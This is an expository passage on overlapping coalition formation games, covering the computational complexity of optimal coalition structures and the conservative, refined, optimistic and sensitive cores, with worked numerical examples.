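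Suppose the elements are the numbers 1 to 6 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}. The first two sets together contain each element exactly once, so their agents earn 6 each and the third earns 5 alone, for a total of 17. If {1, 5, 6} replaces {4, 5, 6}, any two of the sets share an element, so only one set agent can get all its elements and the best total is 16. Deciding whether the agents can earn 17 is the same as deciding whether an exact cover exists.

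Overlap makes this case hard. If every agent had only 1 unit, the pairs would have to be disjoint, and the planner would have to find the most valuable matching in a network, a problem that has had fast algorithms since the 1960s. In threshold task games, by contrast, overlap made the planner's problem easier because any agent's units could replace any other's.

### Three limits that are needed together

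The exact cover proof allows complicated patterns of cooperation, so a natural next step is to restrict who can work with whom. An interaction graph does this by connecting agents that can cooperate directly. A coalition can earn something only if its members form a connected part of the graph. The simplest connected graph is a tree, which has no loops. One example is a company hierarchy in which people work directly only with their manager and subordinates.

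Finding the most valuable set of coalitions can be hard even when the interaction graph is a tree, if coalitions can be large. Suppose one central agent can work with any number of others, but some of the others conflict with each other. A coalition earns 1 for each member besides the central agent if no members conflict, and nothing otherwise. The interaction graph is a tree because every link goes through the central agent, but finding the best coalition means finding the largest group of other agents without conflicts. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Zick and colleagues also use it to prove hardness for large coalitions on a tree.

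Zick and colleagues contrast their result with a theorem by Gabrielle Demange, which implies that games on trees are easy when coalitions are disjoint and separate teams never lose by merging. The example with conflicts violates the second condition because merging can destroy a team's value, and the problem is hard even if every agent has a single unit and no coalitions overlap.

The planner therefore needs three limits at once if the value function can take any form:

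| Limit removed | What the planner may then have to solve |
|---|---|
| Agents have few units | A knapsack problem, even with a single agent |
| The interaction graph has few or no loops | An exact cover problem, even with pairs and 3 units per agent |
| Coalitions are small | An independent set problem, even on a tree |

### A fast algorithm for pairs on a tree

With all three limits in place, an algorithm by Zick and colleagues finds the best plan in time polynomial in the number of agents and the largest number of units any agent has. It applies to coalitions of at most two agents on a tree.

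The algorithm picks one agent as the root and works up from the ends of the branches. For each agent, it calculates the most that the agent and all the agents below it can earn, depending on how many units the agent spends on that part of the tree. The agent can use its other units to work with the agent above it.

It adds the agents directly below, called children, one at a time. Let *F*ⱼ(*w*) be the most an agent can earn together with its first *j* children and everyone below them, if the agent spends *w* units on them and on its own solo work. *F*₀(*w*) is what the agent earns from *w* units alone. For each further child,

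*F*ⱼ(*w*) = max [ *F*ⱼ₋₁(*w* − *a*) + *p*(*a*, *b*) + *G*(*W* − *b*) ].

Here *a* is the number of units the agent contributes to working with the new child, and *b* is the number the child contributes. The pair can earn at most *p*(*a*, *b*) with these units. The child owns *W* units, so it has *W* − *b* left for the agents below it, and *G* gives the most that part of the tree can earn with them. The algorithm has already computed *G* while processing that branch. It tries all permitted values of *a* and *b* and keeps the best result.

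In the first example of a threshold task game, three agents have 2 units each, and a task needs 3 units and pays 1. Suppose agent 2 can work with agents 1 and 3, but those two can't work with each other. If agent 2 is the root, the algorithm fills in the following table.

| Units agent 2 spends | Agent 2 alone | With agent 1 added | With agents 1 and 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
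| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the last entry, agent 2 gives one unit to agent 3, who adds two units and completes a task. Agent 2 has one unit left, and the previous column shows that this is enough to earn 1 with agent 1. The total is 2, as before. If the algorithm records which choice produced each entry, it can also reconstruct the teams.

The saving is large because an agent's decisions affect the rest of the tree only through the number of units it has left. With 100 agents that own 10 units each, the algorithm compares about 72,000 combinations in these steps, besides working out what each pair can earn. A table covering every combination of the agents' units would have 11¹⁰⁰ entries.

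### Networks with loops

Many networks are close to being trees, and a measure called treewidth expresses how close. It is defined by placing the agents in groups, which may share members, and arranging the groups in a tree. Any two agents that interact must appear together in at least one group, and the groups containing a given agent must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group in the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible.

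A tree with at least two agents has a treewidth of 1. A ring of four agents has a treewidth of 2, because its agents can be placed in the groups {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. If every agent can work with every other, all of them must be in one group, so the treewidth is the number of agents minus one.

Zick and colleagues extend their algorithm to track the units of a group of agents instead of a single agent. For treewidth *k*, the running time is polynomial in the number of agents and in *W*ᵏ⁺¹, where *W* is the largest number of units any agent has. If each agent has 10 units, two agents have 121 possible combinations of remaining units, three have 1,331, and eleven have about 285 billion.

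The extension suits agents that cooperate mainly with their neighbours, such as sensors along a road. It is little help for software agents that can all contact each other, unless something else limits which pairs are worth considering. A planner could rule out unpromising pairs to reduce the treewidth, but it would then find the best plan only among those that use the remaining pairs.

### Restricting how teams earn money

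Zick and colleagues also study linear bottleneck games, in which neither loops nor large teams make the most valuable set of coalitions hard to find. Agents in these games can divide their resources into fractions. Each task needs a particular set of agents, and its value is proportional to the smallest contribution any of them makes. For example, if two agents earn 1 for each hour they spend together, and one offers three hours and the other two, they earn 2.

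The planner can write this as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The variables are the amounts of each task, and the limits keep each agent within its resources. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the planner can find the best plan quickly if it has a list of the possible tasks.

Suppose three agents have one hour each and every pair earns 1 per hour of joint work. With disjoint teams, one pair works for an hour and the third agent is idle, so the total is 1. If each agent instead spends half an hour with each of the others, the total is 1.5. But if a project paid only after both partners had spent a full hour on it, the agents could finish just one, and overlap would not raise the total. The linear program assumes that earnings are proportional to effort, so it does not apply to projects with such a threshold.

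### Evolutionary search for feasible plans

Identities also matter when agents refuse certain tasks. In the earlier example with A, B and C, suppose that C will work only on type 2 tasks. A and B have only 5 memory units between them, so the group can do just one type 1 task and can no longer carry out the plan worth 7. The best plan is now two type 2 tasks, for a total of 6. The combined stocks haven't changed, so the pooled knapsack search would still return 7.

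Checking a proposed plan remains easy. For each resource, the units can be treated as a flow through a network that links agents to the tasks they accept. The plan works if every chosen task can receive enough units of each resource without any agent exceeding its stock. *On the computational complexity of task-oriented overlapping coalition structure generation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses flow networks for checks of this kind. Its checks take polynomial time in the number of agents and tasks, while its search for the best structure takes exponential time.

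Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Overlapping Coalition Structure Generation in Task-Based Settings*, use approximate search. In their model, agents have limited resources and respond only to tasks that interest them. Every agent must belong to at least one coalition, and no two coalitions may take on the same task. They show that finding the best structure remains intractable even under restrictive assumptions.

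The method is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a collection of candidate solutions, combines and randomly changes them, and favours the better ones in the next round. A random change can easily assign the same units to two coalitions, so the algorithm needs a way to repair candidates that break the rules.

*A Task-oriented heuristic for repairing infeasible solutions to overlapping coalition structure generation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, represents each candidate solution as a two-dimensional table of zeros and ones and repairs the infeasible ones. One can picture a row for each task and a column for each agent, with a 1 wherever an agent joins the coalition for that task. Coalitions can easily overlap because a column can contain several 1s, but the table doesn't prevent an agent from joining more coalitions than its resources allow.

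For example, a candidate might assign A alone to two type 1 tasks, which is infeasible because each task needs 3 memory units and A has only 3 in total. If C accepts type 1 tasks again, a repair could keep A on one task and replace it with B and C on the other. The 2020 method makes such repairs task by task. Zhang and colleagues found it efficient and effective compared with an older agent-by-agent method when coalitions competed fiercely for scarce resources.

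The running time of the 2025 algorithm grows with the fourth power of the problem's size, and the running time of its new repair procedure grows with the cube. Doubling the size of a large problem therefore multiplies the time by about 16 for the full search and 8 for a repair. This is far better than exponential growth, but the algorithm could still be slow for a system that has to reassign thousands of agents every few seconds.

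Zhang and colleagues compared the 2025 algorithm with a task-oriented heuristic and a hybrid algorithm, and also applied it to a pursuit-evasion problem, in which teams of agents chase moving targets. They report that it was better than both at finding feasible structures and that it adapted well to different problem sizes and resource levels. Feasibility is hard to achieve when resources are scarce, but it is a much weaker standard than maximum value. In the original example, assigning A, B and C to a single type 2 task is feasible and includes every agent, but it earns only 3 of a possible 7.

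## Stability in the 2010 game model, worked through with two companies

Finding the most valuable set of coalitions determines which projects go ahead, but not how the agents divide the earnings. A bad division can make a good plan fail by giving self-interested agents a reason to leave. Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2010) define when a plan and a division of its earnings are stable, and illustrate the definitions with two construction companies that are partners in two projects, a university campus and a hospital.

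Company 1 has 4 units of resources and company 2 has 6. A large job needs 5 units and pays 15, and a small job needs 4 units and pays 10. Together the companies have 10 units, exactly enough for two large jobs, which pay 30 in total. No other combination pays more than 25.

### The payoff rules

Because only contributors share a coalition's earnings, partners can move money freely within a project but not between projects. An agent that does well in the hospital project can compensate only its partners there. Chalkiadakis and colleagues take this rule from a 1974 paper by Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze, who argued that agents may form separate coalitions because some of them cannot work together and share what they earn.

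The other rule guarantees each agent at least what it could earn alone. Company 1 could earn 10 from one small job, and company 2 could earn 15 from one large job, with one unit left over. The rule applies to an agent's total, so a company may accept very little from one project if it earns enough from the other.

The four outcomes below all involve two large jobs. In each cell, the first number is for company 1 and the second is for company 2.

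| Outcome | Units for the campus | Units for the hospital | Pay from the campus | Pay from the hospital | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 7 and 8 | 9 and 6 | 16 and 14 |
| B | 1 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 | 15 and 15 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 12 | 12 and 3 | 15 and 15 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 | 15 and 15 |

Outcome A is in none of the three versions of the core, B is only in the conservative core, C is in the conservative and refined cores, and D is in all three. B, C and D pay each company the same total, so they differ in which project the money comes from and how many units each company has put into that project.

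### The conservative core

The conservative core assumes the harshest reaction to a deviation. An agent that changes its contribution to any project loses its pay from every project it shares with agents that stay. It therefore has no reason to leave any units in those projects, and a deviating group gets only what its members earn among themselves. A deviation is profitable only if every member of the group ends up with more than before.

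In outcome A, company 2 receives 14. It can withdraw all 6 units and do a large job alone for 15, so the outcome is not in the conservative core.

The payoff rules already exclude outcome A, because company 2 receives less than it could earn alone. With only two agents, this requirement excludes every outcome in which one company could gain by leaving on its own, so a permitted outcome can fall outside the conservative core only if both companies can gain together. For example, suppose they work separately, with company 1 doing a small job for 10 and company 2 a large one for 15. This outcome satisfies both payoff rules, but by pooling their units the companies could do two large jobs and earn 5 more, enough to give each an extra 2.5.

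Outcome B moves 1 of the hospital's earnings from company 1 to company 2, so each company receives 15. Alone, company 1 can earn only 10 and company 2 only 15, so neither would gain by acting alone. They cannot both gain by acting together either, because they already earn the maximum of 30. Outcome B is therefore in the conservative core.

### The refined core

In outcome B, company 2 has 4 units in the campus project, exactly enough for a small job. If it moves them to a small job, it earns 10 instead of the 8 it receives from the campus. Under the conservative assumption, company 2 also loses its 7 from the hospital, so its total falls from 15 to 10. But the hospital project still has all its units, and company 1 may see no reason to change how that project's earnings are divided.

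The refined core therefore lets deviators keep their pay from any project whose contributions they leave unchanged. Company 2 would earn 10 from the small job and 7 from the hospital, or 17 instead of 15, so outcome B is not in the refined core. The move would reduce the companies' combined earnings from 30 to 25, and company 1 would earn only 8, all from the hospital.

The penalty applies to the whole deviating group. If two agents deviate together and one of them withdraws from a project that both share with an outsider, both lose their payoffs from that project.

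In outcome C, each company divides its units equally between the projects. A company that leaves one project frees 2 or 3 units, too few for any job. If it leaves both, company 1 earns 10 and company 2 earns 15, no more than the 15 each earns now. So outcome C is in the refined core, even though company 1 receives only 3 for the campus and company 2 only 3 for the hospital.

### The optimistic core

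The refined rule is still harsh when a project has more units than it needs. In an example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, company 1 puts all 4 of its units into the campus project and company 2 puts in 3, for a total of 7 when the project needs only 5. Company 2's other 3 units are in the hospital project, where they earn nothing. If company 2 moved the 2 surplus units to the hospital, both projects would have the 5 units they need. Under the refined rule, company 2 would lose all its pay from the campus even though the move would not harm that project.

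The optimistic core assumes that partners care only about their own pay. After a deviation, the agents that stay in a project first receive what they received before. The deviators may then take whatever is left of the project's earnings, even if the project had to switch to a less valuable task.

Outcome C fails this test. Company 2 can cut its campus contribution from 3 units to 2, which leaves the project with 4 units, enough for a small job worth 10. Company 1 takes its usual 3 and company 2 takes the other 7. Company 2 also leaves the hospital, giving up 3. It now has 4 free units, one from the campus and three from the hospital, and uses them to earn 10 from a small job of its own. This raises its total from 15 to 17.

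The same move does not work in outcome D. Company 1 receives 7 from the campus, so company 2 would get only 3 of the 10 that the smaller campus job pays, plus 10 from its own small job, for a total of 13. If it cut its hospital contribution and left the campus, it would get 2 plus 10, or 12. If it left both projects, it would earn 15, no more than it has now. Company 1 would need all 4 of its units to do any job alone, and that job would pay only 10. Outcome D is therefore in the optimistic core.

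Outcomes C and D differ in how much company 2 would lose by moving. It always gains 10 from the new job, but it loses 5 at the reduced project, whose value drops from 15 to 10, and all its pay from the project it leaves. The move is therefore profitable if company 2 receives less than 5 from either project, as it does from the hospital in outcome C. With this equal split of units, an outcome is in the optimistic core exactly when company 2 receives at least 5 from each project and between 15 and 20 in total.

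### Games where one core is empty and another is not

Every outcome in the optimistic core is also in the refined core, and every outcome in the refined core is also in the conservative core. This is because a more lenient reaction only adds to the deviators' options. A deviator who expects to keep their pay from untouched projects can still leave all of them.

In some games, the refined core is empty but the conservative core is not. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can do two joint projects, each of which takes half of each agent's time and pays 10. Agent 1 could instead earn 5 by working alone full-time, and agents 2 and 3 could together earn 9 from a project that takes half of agent 2's time and all of agent 3's. The best plan is for agents 1 and 2 to do both of their projects, which earns 20 in total. If they take 10 each, the outcome is in the conservative core, because agents 2 and 3 could earn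 only 9 by themselves.

Under the refined rule, agent 2 can leave one joint project, keep its pay from the other and work with agent 3. To prevent this, each joint project must pay agent 2 at least 9. That leaves at most 2 for agent 1, who can earn 5 alone, so no division is stable.

This game simplifies an example in *Arbitration and Stability in Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Zick, Markakis and Elkind, 2014). In the original, agents 1 and 2 can also do a single full-time project worth 20. If they choose it and take 10 each, the outcome is in the refined core, because agent 2 can no longer free half its time without losing all its pay. Merging two projects into one can make a partnership more stable, even if the merged project earns no more than the two did separately.

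The 2010 paper's own example for this claim has seven agents and contains a mistake. The outcome that the paper places in the conservative core gives agents 2, 3, 6 and 7 a total of 201. These four could leave together, keep two tasks worth 100 each that they already do among themselves, and use their spare units for a task worth 2. They would then have 202 to share, enough to make all four better off.

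The paper's example of a game with an empty optimistic core and a non-empty refined core is correct. Three agents have 8 units each. A large task needs 6 units from every agent and is worth 300, and a small task needs 4 units in total from any of the agents and is worth 2. After the large task, each agent has 2 units left, so any two can do the small task without the third. Any agent that receives part of the 2 can expect the other two to exclude it, much as in the earlier three-agent game where only one pair could work at a time.

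Under the refined rule, the agents can prevent this by putting more into the large task than it needs. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each contribute 7 units to it and agent 3 contributes 6. Agents 1 and 2 then each put 1 unit into the small task, and agent 3 puts in 2. No two agents have 4 units between them outside the large task, and an agent that took back a surplus unit would lose its share of the 300. Under the optimistic rule, an agent can take back surplus units without penalty, so the dispute over the small task starts again.

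### When every group is paid enough

Checking directly whether an outcome is in the conservative core would require considering every group, every structure it could form and every way to divide the earnings. Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper reduces this to one comparison for each group. Let *v*\*(*S*) be the most that group *S* could earn by itself, using any overlapping structure among its members. An outcome is in the conservative core if and only if every group *S* receives at least *v*\*(*S*) in total.

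For the two companies, this means that company 1 must receive at least 10, company 2 at least 15, and both together at least 30. The conservative core therefore consists of the outcomes that pay out 30 in total, with company 1 receiving between 10 and 15 and company 2 receiving the rest.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If a group already receives at least *v*\*(*S*), its members cannot all gain by leaving, because their new payments would have to add up to more than the group can earn.

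The other direction is harder because money must stay within each coalition, so a group may be able to earn more in total without being able to share the gain among all its members. Zick, Markakis and Elkind give an example with three agents and no overlap. Any two or three agents together earn 6, and an agent alone earns 1. All three work together and take 2 each. They could earn 7 by splitting into a pair and a single agent, but the single agent would get only 1, so it would not agree. Theorem 1 still holds, because two of the agents can leave and take 3 each.

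The proof shows that an underpaid group always contains a smaller group like this pair. It starts with a structure in which the underpaid group would earn more in total than it does now. Some members may still lose, so Chalkiadakis and colleagues choose the structure and the division that minimise these members' combined loss. They colour an agent green if it would gain, white if its earnings would stay the same, and red if it would lose. At least one agent is green because the group's total has gone up.

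The proof then uses a graph of possible transfers. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the two share a coalition that pays the first agent something, since that agent could hand over part of its pay. No chain of arrows leads from a green agent to a red one, because the agents could then pass a small sum along it and reduce the combined loss, which is already as small as possible.

A green agent and all the agents it can reach through the arrows form a set whose members are all green or white. No member receives money from a coalition with an agent outside the set, because an arrow would then lead out of it. The members can therefore leave without the others, form the same coalitions among themselves and receive at least the same pay. If the green agent then passes a little money to each white one, everyone in the set gains. In the three-agent example, the pair is green, the single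 agent is red, and no arrow connects the pair to the single agent.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues apply the theorem to the set of all agents, *N*, and show that every outcome in the conservative core maximises social welfare. In such an outcome, the agents together receive at least *v*\*(*N*). They cannot receive more than their coalitions earn, and no structure earns more than *v*\*(*N*), so their coalitions must earn exactly that amount. Outcomes in the refined and optimistic cores also maximise social welfare, because they belong to the conservative core. The converse is false, since outcome A earns the maximum of 30 but is unstable because of how it divides that sum.

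### Thresholds and the continuity assumption

The theorem assumes that extra resources never reduce a coalition's value, that total earnings have an upper limit, and that the agents never need more than some fixed number of coalitions. It also assumes that value is continuous, so a tiny change in contributions changes earnings only slightly. The proof needs continuity to guarantee that some structure has the smallest combined loss, since otherwise the loss might approach a limit that no structure reaches.

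Threshold task games violate the continuity assumption. A team with 4.99 units earns 10 and a team with 5 earns 15. Theorem 1 as stated therefore does not cover the two-company game or any of the paper's other threshold games.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that the proof can be adapted, and they give a separate argument that conservative-core outcomes maximise welfare in threshold task games. This argument relies on units from different agents being interchangeable. If the agents could earn more with a different set of tasks, they can assign units so that every agent contributes to every new task in proportion to its total stock. Every task can then pay every agent, so the rule that money stays within a coalition no longer limits how they divide the total. Each agent receives its old pay plus an equal share of the gain.

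For example, suppose the companies work separately and earn 10 and 15. They could instead share two large jobs that need 5 units each, with company 1 putting 2 of its 4 units into each job and company 2 putting in 3 of its 6. Together the jobs pay 30, which is 5 more than the companies earned separately, so the companies can take 12.5 and 17.5.

The same rearrangement works within any group, so it also proves the full statement of Theorem 1 for threshold task games, without the graph. But it can produce very complicated teams. If a hundred agents have fifty tasks, every agent belongs to fifty coalitions. The model ignores the effort real agents would need to coordinate across all of them.

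Zick, Markakis and Elkind replace continuity with the weaker assumption that, for any bundle of resources, some structure uses the whole bundle and earns the most that the bundle can earn. Threshold task games satisfy this because a bundle is enough for only finitely many sets of tasks, and any leftover units can join an existing team. Their version of the theorem also covers other ways the remaining partners might react to a deviation. They describe these reactions with an arbitration function, which sets how much each coalition gives the agents that deviated.

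### Balancedness

We can use Theorem 1 to check whether a given outcome is stable, but not whether a game has any stable outcome. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a condition, called balancedness, that determines whether a game without overlap has one.

The condition gives each group *S* a weight *δ*(*S*) of zero or more, such that the weights of the groups containing any given agent add up to 1. One can think of the weights as shares of time, with each agent dividing its time among the groups it might join. The game is balanced if, for every such choice of weights,

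Σ *δ*(*S*) × *v*(*S*) ≤ *v*(*N*).

The core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced. The earlier game is an example. Three agents have 2 units each, and a task needs 3 units and pays 1. Each pair can earn 1, so each pair must receive at least 1. Adding these three requirements counts every agent twice, so the agents need at least 1.5 in total, which is the same as giving each pair a weight of ½. They earn 2 with overlap, which is enough, but only 1 without it, so no division can then satisfy all three pairs.

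Chalkiadakis and colleagues extend the condition to overlapping coalitions. They start from a particular coalition structure and ask whether some division of its earnings would put it in the conservative core. The unknown payments have to satisfy a list of linear conditions, one for each group that might leave and one for each coalition that has to divide its earnings. A standard result about linear programs, called duality, turns this into a condition on weights. Each coalition *r* in the structure now has a weight *ρ*(*r*) as well. For every coalition and each of its members, the coalition's weight plus the weights of all groups containing that member must equal 1. A stable division exists if every such choice of weights satisfies

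Σ *δ*(*S*) × *v*\*(*S*) + Σ *ρ*(*r*) × *v*(*r*) ≤ *v*\*(*N*),

and only then. Zick, Markakis and Elkind found a gap in the 2010 proof of this result and published a correction.

The paper also gives a simpler test, which does not need the extra weights for coalitions. It uses a classical game without overlap in which each group *S* is worth *v*\*(*S*). The conservative core of the overlapping game is non-empty exactly when the core of this classical game is non-empty. If a division of the total is stable in the classical game, the agents can achieve it with any structure that earns the maximum.

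The earlier example with stocks of 9, 1 and 1 illustrates the test. One task needs 8 units and pays 100, and the other needs 2 and pays 1. Agent 1 can earn 101 with either of the other two agents, who can earn 1 together. With a weight of ½ on each pair, the sum is (101 + 101 + 1) / 2 = 101.5. All three agents together can earn only 101, so the conservative core is empty.

Overlap can change how much each group can earn, but once these amounts are known, the conservative core is no different from the core of an ordinary game. Zick, Markakis and Elkind (2012), who first proved this result in *Stability via Convexity and LP Duality in OCF Games*, point out that computing *v*\*(*S*) can be hard in itself, and that their proof does not provide a fast way to turn a stable division of the total into payments from individual projects.

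### Convexity

Balancedness involves checking infinitely many sets of weights. Convexity is a simpler condition that also guarantees a stable outcome. A classical game is convex if a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one that it contains. Shapley proved that every convex game has a non-empty core. If the agents join one at a time, in any order, and each receives the amount by which it raises the group's earnings, the resulting division is stable.

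The two companies form a convex game. If company 1 joins first, it receives 10, and company 2 receives the 20 it adds to bring the total to 30. If company 2 joins first, each company receives 15. These two divisions are the ends of the range of stable divisions.

Convexity is more complicated to define when coalitions overlap, because an increase in total earnings does not show who can receive the money. Chalkiadakis and colleagues therefore define it in terms of whole agreements. Suppose some newcomers can join a small group without making any of its members worse off. Any larger group that contains the small one must then be able to take in the same newcomers, give them at least as good a deal, and leave none of its own members worse off than under their existing agreement.

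A game with this property has a non-empty conservative core, given the same technical assumptions as in Theorem 1. The proof adds agents one at a time, and each new agent takes as much as it can without reducing the payoffs of the agents already there. This gives a procedure for finding a stable outcome, but each step can require solving an NP-hard problem.

The link to classical games implies that the conservative core is non-empty if the classical game with values *v*\*(*S*) is convex. Zick, Markakis and Elkind prove that every game that meets the 2010 condition also meets this weaker one.

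A game with four agents meets only the weaker condition. Agents 1 and 2 can do a job together that pays 1, and so can agents 3 and 4. Each job takes both agents' full time. A group earns 1 for each of these pairs it contains, so the classical game is convex, and everyone taking ½ is stable. The 2010 condition, however, also covers an odd agreement in which agents 1, 2 and 3 form a coalition and give all the money to agent 3, who contributes nothing useful. Agent 4 could meanwhile work with agent 3 and keep all of that job's pay. To match both deals, all four together would have to give 1 to agent 3 and 1 to agent 4. They can earn the necessary 2, but agents 3 and 4 would have to share the 1 from their own job, because they cannot receive any of the other job's earnings.

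### How hard it is to check stability

Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that checking whether an outcome is in the conservative core of a threshold task game is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Here, a profitable deviation proves that the outcome is not in the core. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP and, like NP-hard problems, have no known fast algorithm.

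The problem is this hard even with one agent. Suppose the agent is using all its units on one task, and many smaller tasks are available. To find out whether it could do better, it has to solve a knapsack problem. So even the basic rule that an agent receives at least what it could earn alone can be hard to check. The same proof applies to the refined and optimistic cores.

If all the units, thresholds and payments are small whole numbers, the conservative core becomes easy to check. The algorithm builds two tables. One lists the most that any group with *w* units could earn, which it finds by solving a knapsack problem. The other lists the lowest total pay of any group with exactly *w* units. The outcome is stable if the lowest pay is at least as high as the possible earnings for every *w*. For outcomes B, C and D, the comparison looks like this:

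| Units | Group with this many units | Total pay now | Most it could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Company 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 | Company 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | Both companies | 30 | 30 |

The algorithm needs to check only the lowest-paid group for each number of units, because groups with the same number of units could earn the same amount and the lowest-paid one has the most reason to leave. If 100 agents own 10 units each, the table of lowest pay has about 100,000 entries, while there are about 10³⁰ possible groups.

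This shortcut fails for the refined core. Under the conservative rule, a group either leaves or stays, but under the refined rule it also has to decide which shared projects to abandon. An agent in 20 projects has more than a million combinations to choose from. Withdrawing the same number of units can also mean a small loss in one project and a large loss in another, so a group's size and total pay are no longer enough information.

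Chalkiadakis and colleagues show that checking the refined core is coNP-complete even when the numbers are small. In their proof, many agents each have one unit in each of several projects. Some of these units earn an agent 1, and others earn it a very large amount. A new task becomes available that needs *K* units. A deviating group loses all its members' earnings from any project it changes, so it can gain only by leaving projects where every member earns just 1. A group of 4 agents that leaves 3 such projects frees 12 units. The agents must therefore find a group and a set of projects whose sizes multiply to at least *K*, with every member earning only 1 from every project in the set. This is the maximum edge biclique problem, which is NP-hard. The result also holds for the optimistic core, where agents can reduce a contribution as well as withdraw it completely.

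Deciding whether the conservative core is empty is also fast when the numbers are small. The algorithm picks a set of tasks with the highest total value and spreads every agent across all of them, as in the argument about welfare. It then uses a linear program to look for payments that satisfy every group. The program has one condition for each group, far too many to list, but the table method can quickly find a condition that a proposed division violates. Overlap seems to make this problem easier, since Chalkiadakis and colleagues cite a conjecture that the version with disjoint teams and a single type of task is hard even with small numbers.

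The refined and optimistic cores are easier to work with in some games. In linear bottleneck games, where a task's value is proportional to the smallest contribution, Zick, Markakis and Elkind (2012) prove that the optimistic core is never empty. The proof assigns each agent's time a price per unit. The prices are set to minimize the total price of all the agents' time, provided that the prices of the agents needed for each task add up to at least what the task pays per unit. Each agent then receives its price for every unit it works.

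In the earlier game where three agents have one hour each and every pair earns 1 per hour, the price is ½ per hour. Each pair works for half an hour and earns ½, so each partner takes ¼. Suppose agents 1 and 3 each withdraw a quarter of an hour from their work with agent 2 and spend it together. That earns them an extra ¼ in total. But each project with agent 2 now earns only ¼, all of which goes to agent 2, so agents 1 and 3 each lose ¼ from those projects. After counting the extra ¼, their combined pay falls by ¼.

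The linear program that finds the best plan also yields these prices. In their work on tractability, Zick and colleagues show that checking whether an outcome is in the optimistic core takes polynomial time in these games. The companies' building jobs have thresholds, so their game is outside this class.

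## How the remaining partners react when an agent withdraws

The conservative, refined and optimistic cores each assume a different reaction from partners when an agent withdraws resources. Partners could also react in other ways, such as demanding a fine or refusing to work with any agent whose withdrawal harmed a friend of theirs. In *Arbitrators in Overlapping Coalition Formation Games*, Zick and Elkind (2011) therefore made the reaction a separate input to the theory, called an arbitration function. Zick and colleagues developed the idea in their 2014 paper on arbitration.

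### What an arbitration function specifies

An arbitration function takes as input the current outcome, the group that deviates, and the resources this group withdraws from each coalition it shares with outsiders. For each shared coalition, it returns the amount that coalition will pay the deviators afterwards. The deviators' new total is these payments plus whatever they can earn among themselves with the resources they control.

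Zick and Elkind give the example of Alice, who has 4 units, and Bob, who has 1. Together they do a task that needs 5 units and pays 10, of which Alice takes 6 and Bob 4. Alice could withdraw 2 units and do a task of her own that pays 4. The 3 units left in the joint project are enough for a task that pays 7. If Bob still receives 4 and Alice receives the other 3, her total rises from 6 to 7. If she receives nothing from the joint project, her total falls to 4. Whether Alice should deviate therefore depends on the arbitration function, which determines how much she receives from the joint project after she withdraws.

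The function must meet two conditions. First, a coalition cannot pay deviators more than what remains after its other members receive their old pay, so Alice can get at most 3 from the joint project. Second, withdrawing more resources can never increase what a coalition pays deviators. The 2014 version also allows negative payments, which represent fines. In both versions, deviators can take resources out of a shared coalition but cannot add any.

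### Four reactions to the same withdrawal

In their work on tractability, Zick and colleagues compare the rules using an example with three agents and three shared projects. Agents 1 and 3 work on project A, agents 2 and 3 on project B, and all three on project C. Suppose agent 3 earns 3 from A, 4 from B and 5 from C, and wants to leave A for an outside job.

| Rule | What agent 3 keeps | Amount kept | The outside job must pay more than |
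|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Sensitive | Its pay from B | 4 | 8 |
| Refined | Its pay from B and C | 9 | 3 |
| Optimistic | Its pay from B and C, and possibly some from A | 9 or more | 3 or less |

Under the optimistic rule, agent 3 can gain by leaving some of its resources in A. Suppose A pays 8, of which agent 1 receives 5 and agent 3 receives 3, and would still pay 6 with half of agent 3's contribution. Agent 1 would still receive 5, and agent 3 would keep 1. If the other half of the contribution is enough for the outside job, agent 3 gains as long as that job pays it more than 2.

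Zick and Elkind added the sensitive rule to the three from 2010. Under this rule, if a deviation hurts an agent in one project, that agent refuses to let the deviators be paid in any other project it belongs to. Agent 1 loses out in A and also belongs to C, so agent 3 receives nothing from C. Agent 2 has lost nothing, so agent 3 is still paid as before in B. Agent 3 still has to leave its resources in C, because withdrawing them would hurt agent 2, and agent 3 would then lose its pay from B as well.

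The 2014 paper's formula for a group's best deviation under this rule doesn't account for that last point, so it would let agent 3 withdraw its resources from C and keep its payoff from B. The formula matches the definition when each shared project has only one outside partner.

If there are only two agents, the sensitive and conservative rules are the same, because any withdrawal from a shared project hurts the only other agent. In general, the sensitive core lies between the conservative core and the refined core.

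### The general test for stability

Zick and colleagues prove that, under any arbitration function, an outcome is stable if and only if every group of agents already receives at least as much as it could get from its best deviation, including what the other agents would still give it.

The proof extends that of Theorem 1. If a group fails the test, the same colouring argument shows that it contains a smaller group whose members all gain. These members can deviate by themselves and leave the other members' resources where they were. Because they withdraw less than the whole group would, the shared coalitions give them at least as high a payoff as they would if the whole group deviated.

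Suppose three agents have 2 units each. Every pair has a joint project that uses one unit from each partner and earns 6, and an agent working alone earns 2 per unit. The best plan is to do all three projects, for a total of 18. Now suppose agent 1 gets all the earnings from its project with agent 2, agent 2 gets all those from its project with agent 3, and agent 3 gets all those from its project with agent 1, so each agent receives 6.

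This outcome is in the conservative core. An agent could earn only 4 alone, and a pair could earn at most the 12 it already receives. But agent 2 gets nothing from its project with agent 1, so under the sensitive rule it can leave that project, earn 2 alone and keep its 6 from agent 3. If the partners in each project take 3 each instead, every agent still receives 6, and the outcome is stable under all four rules.

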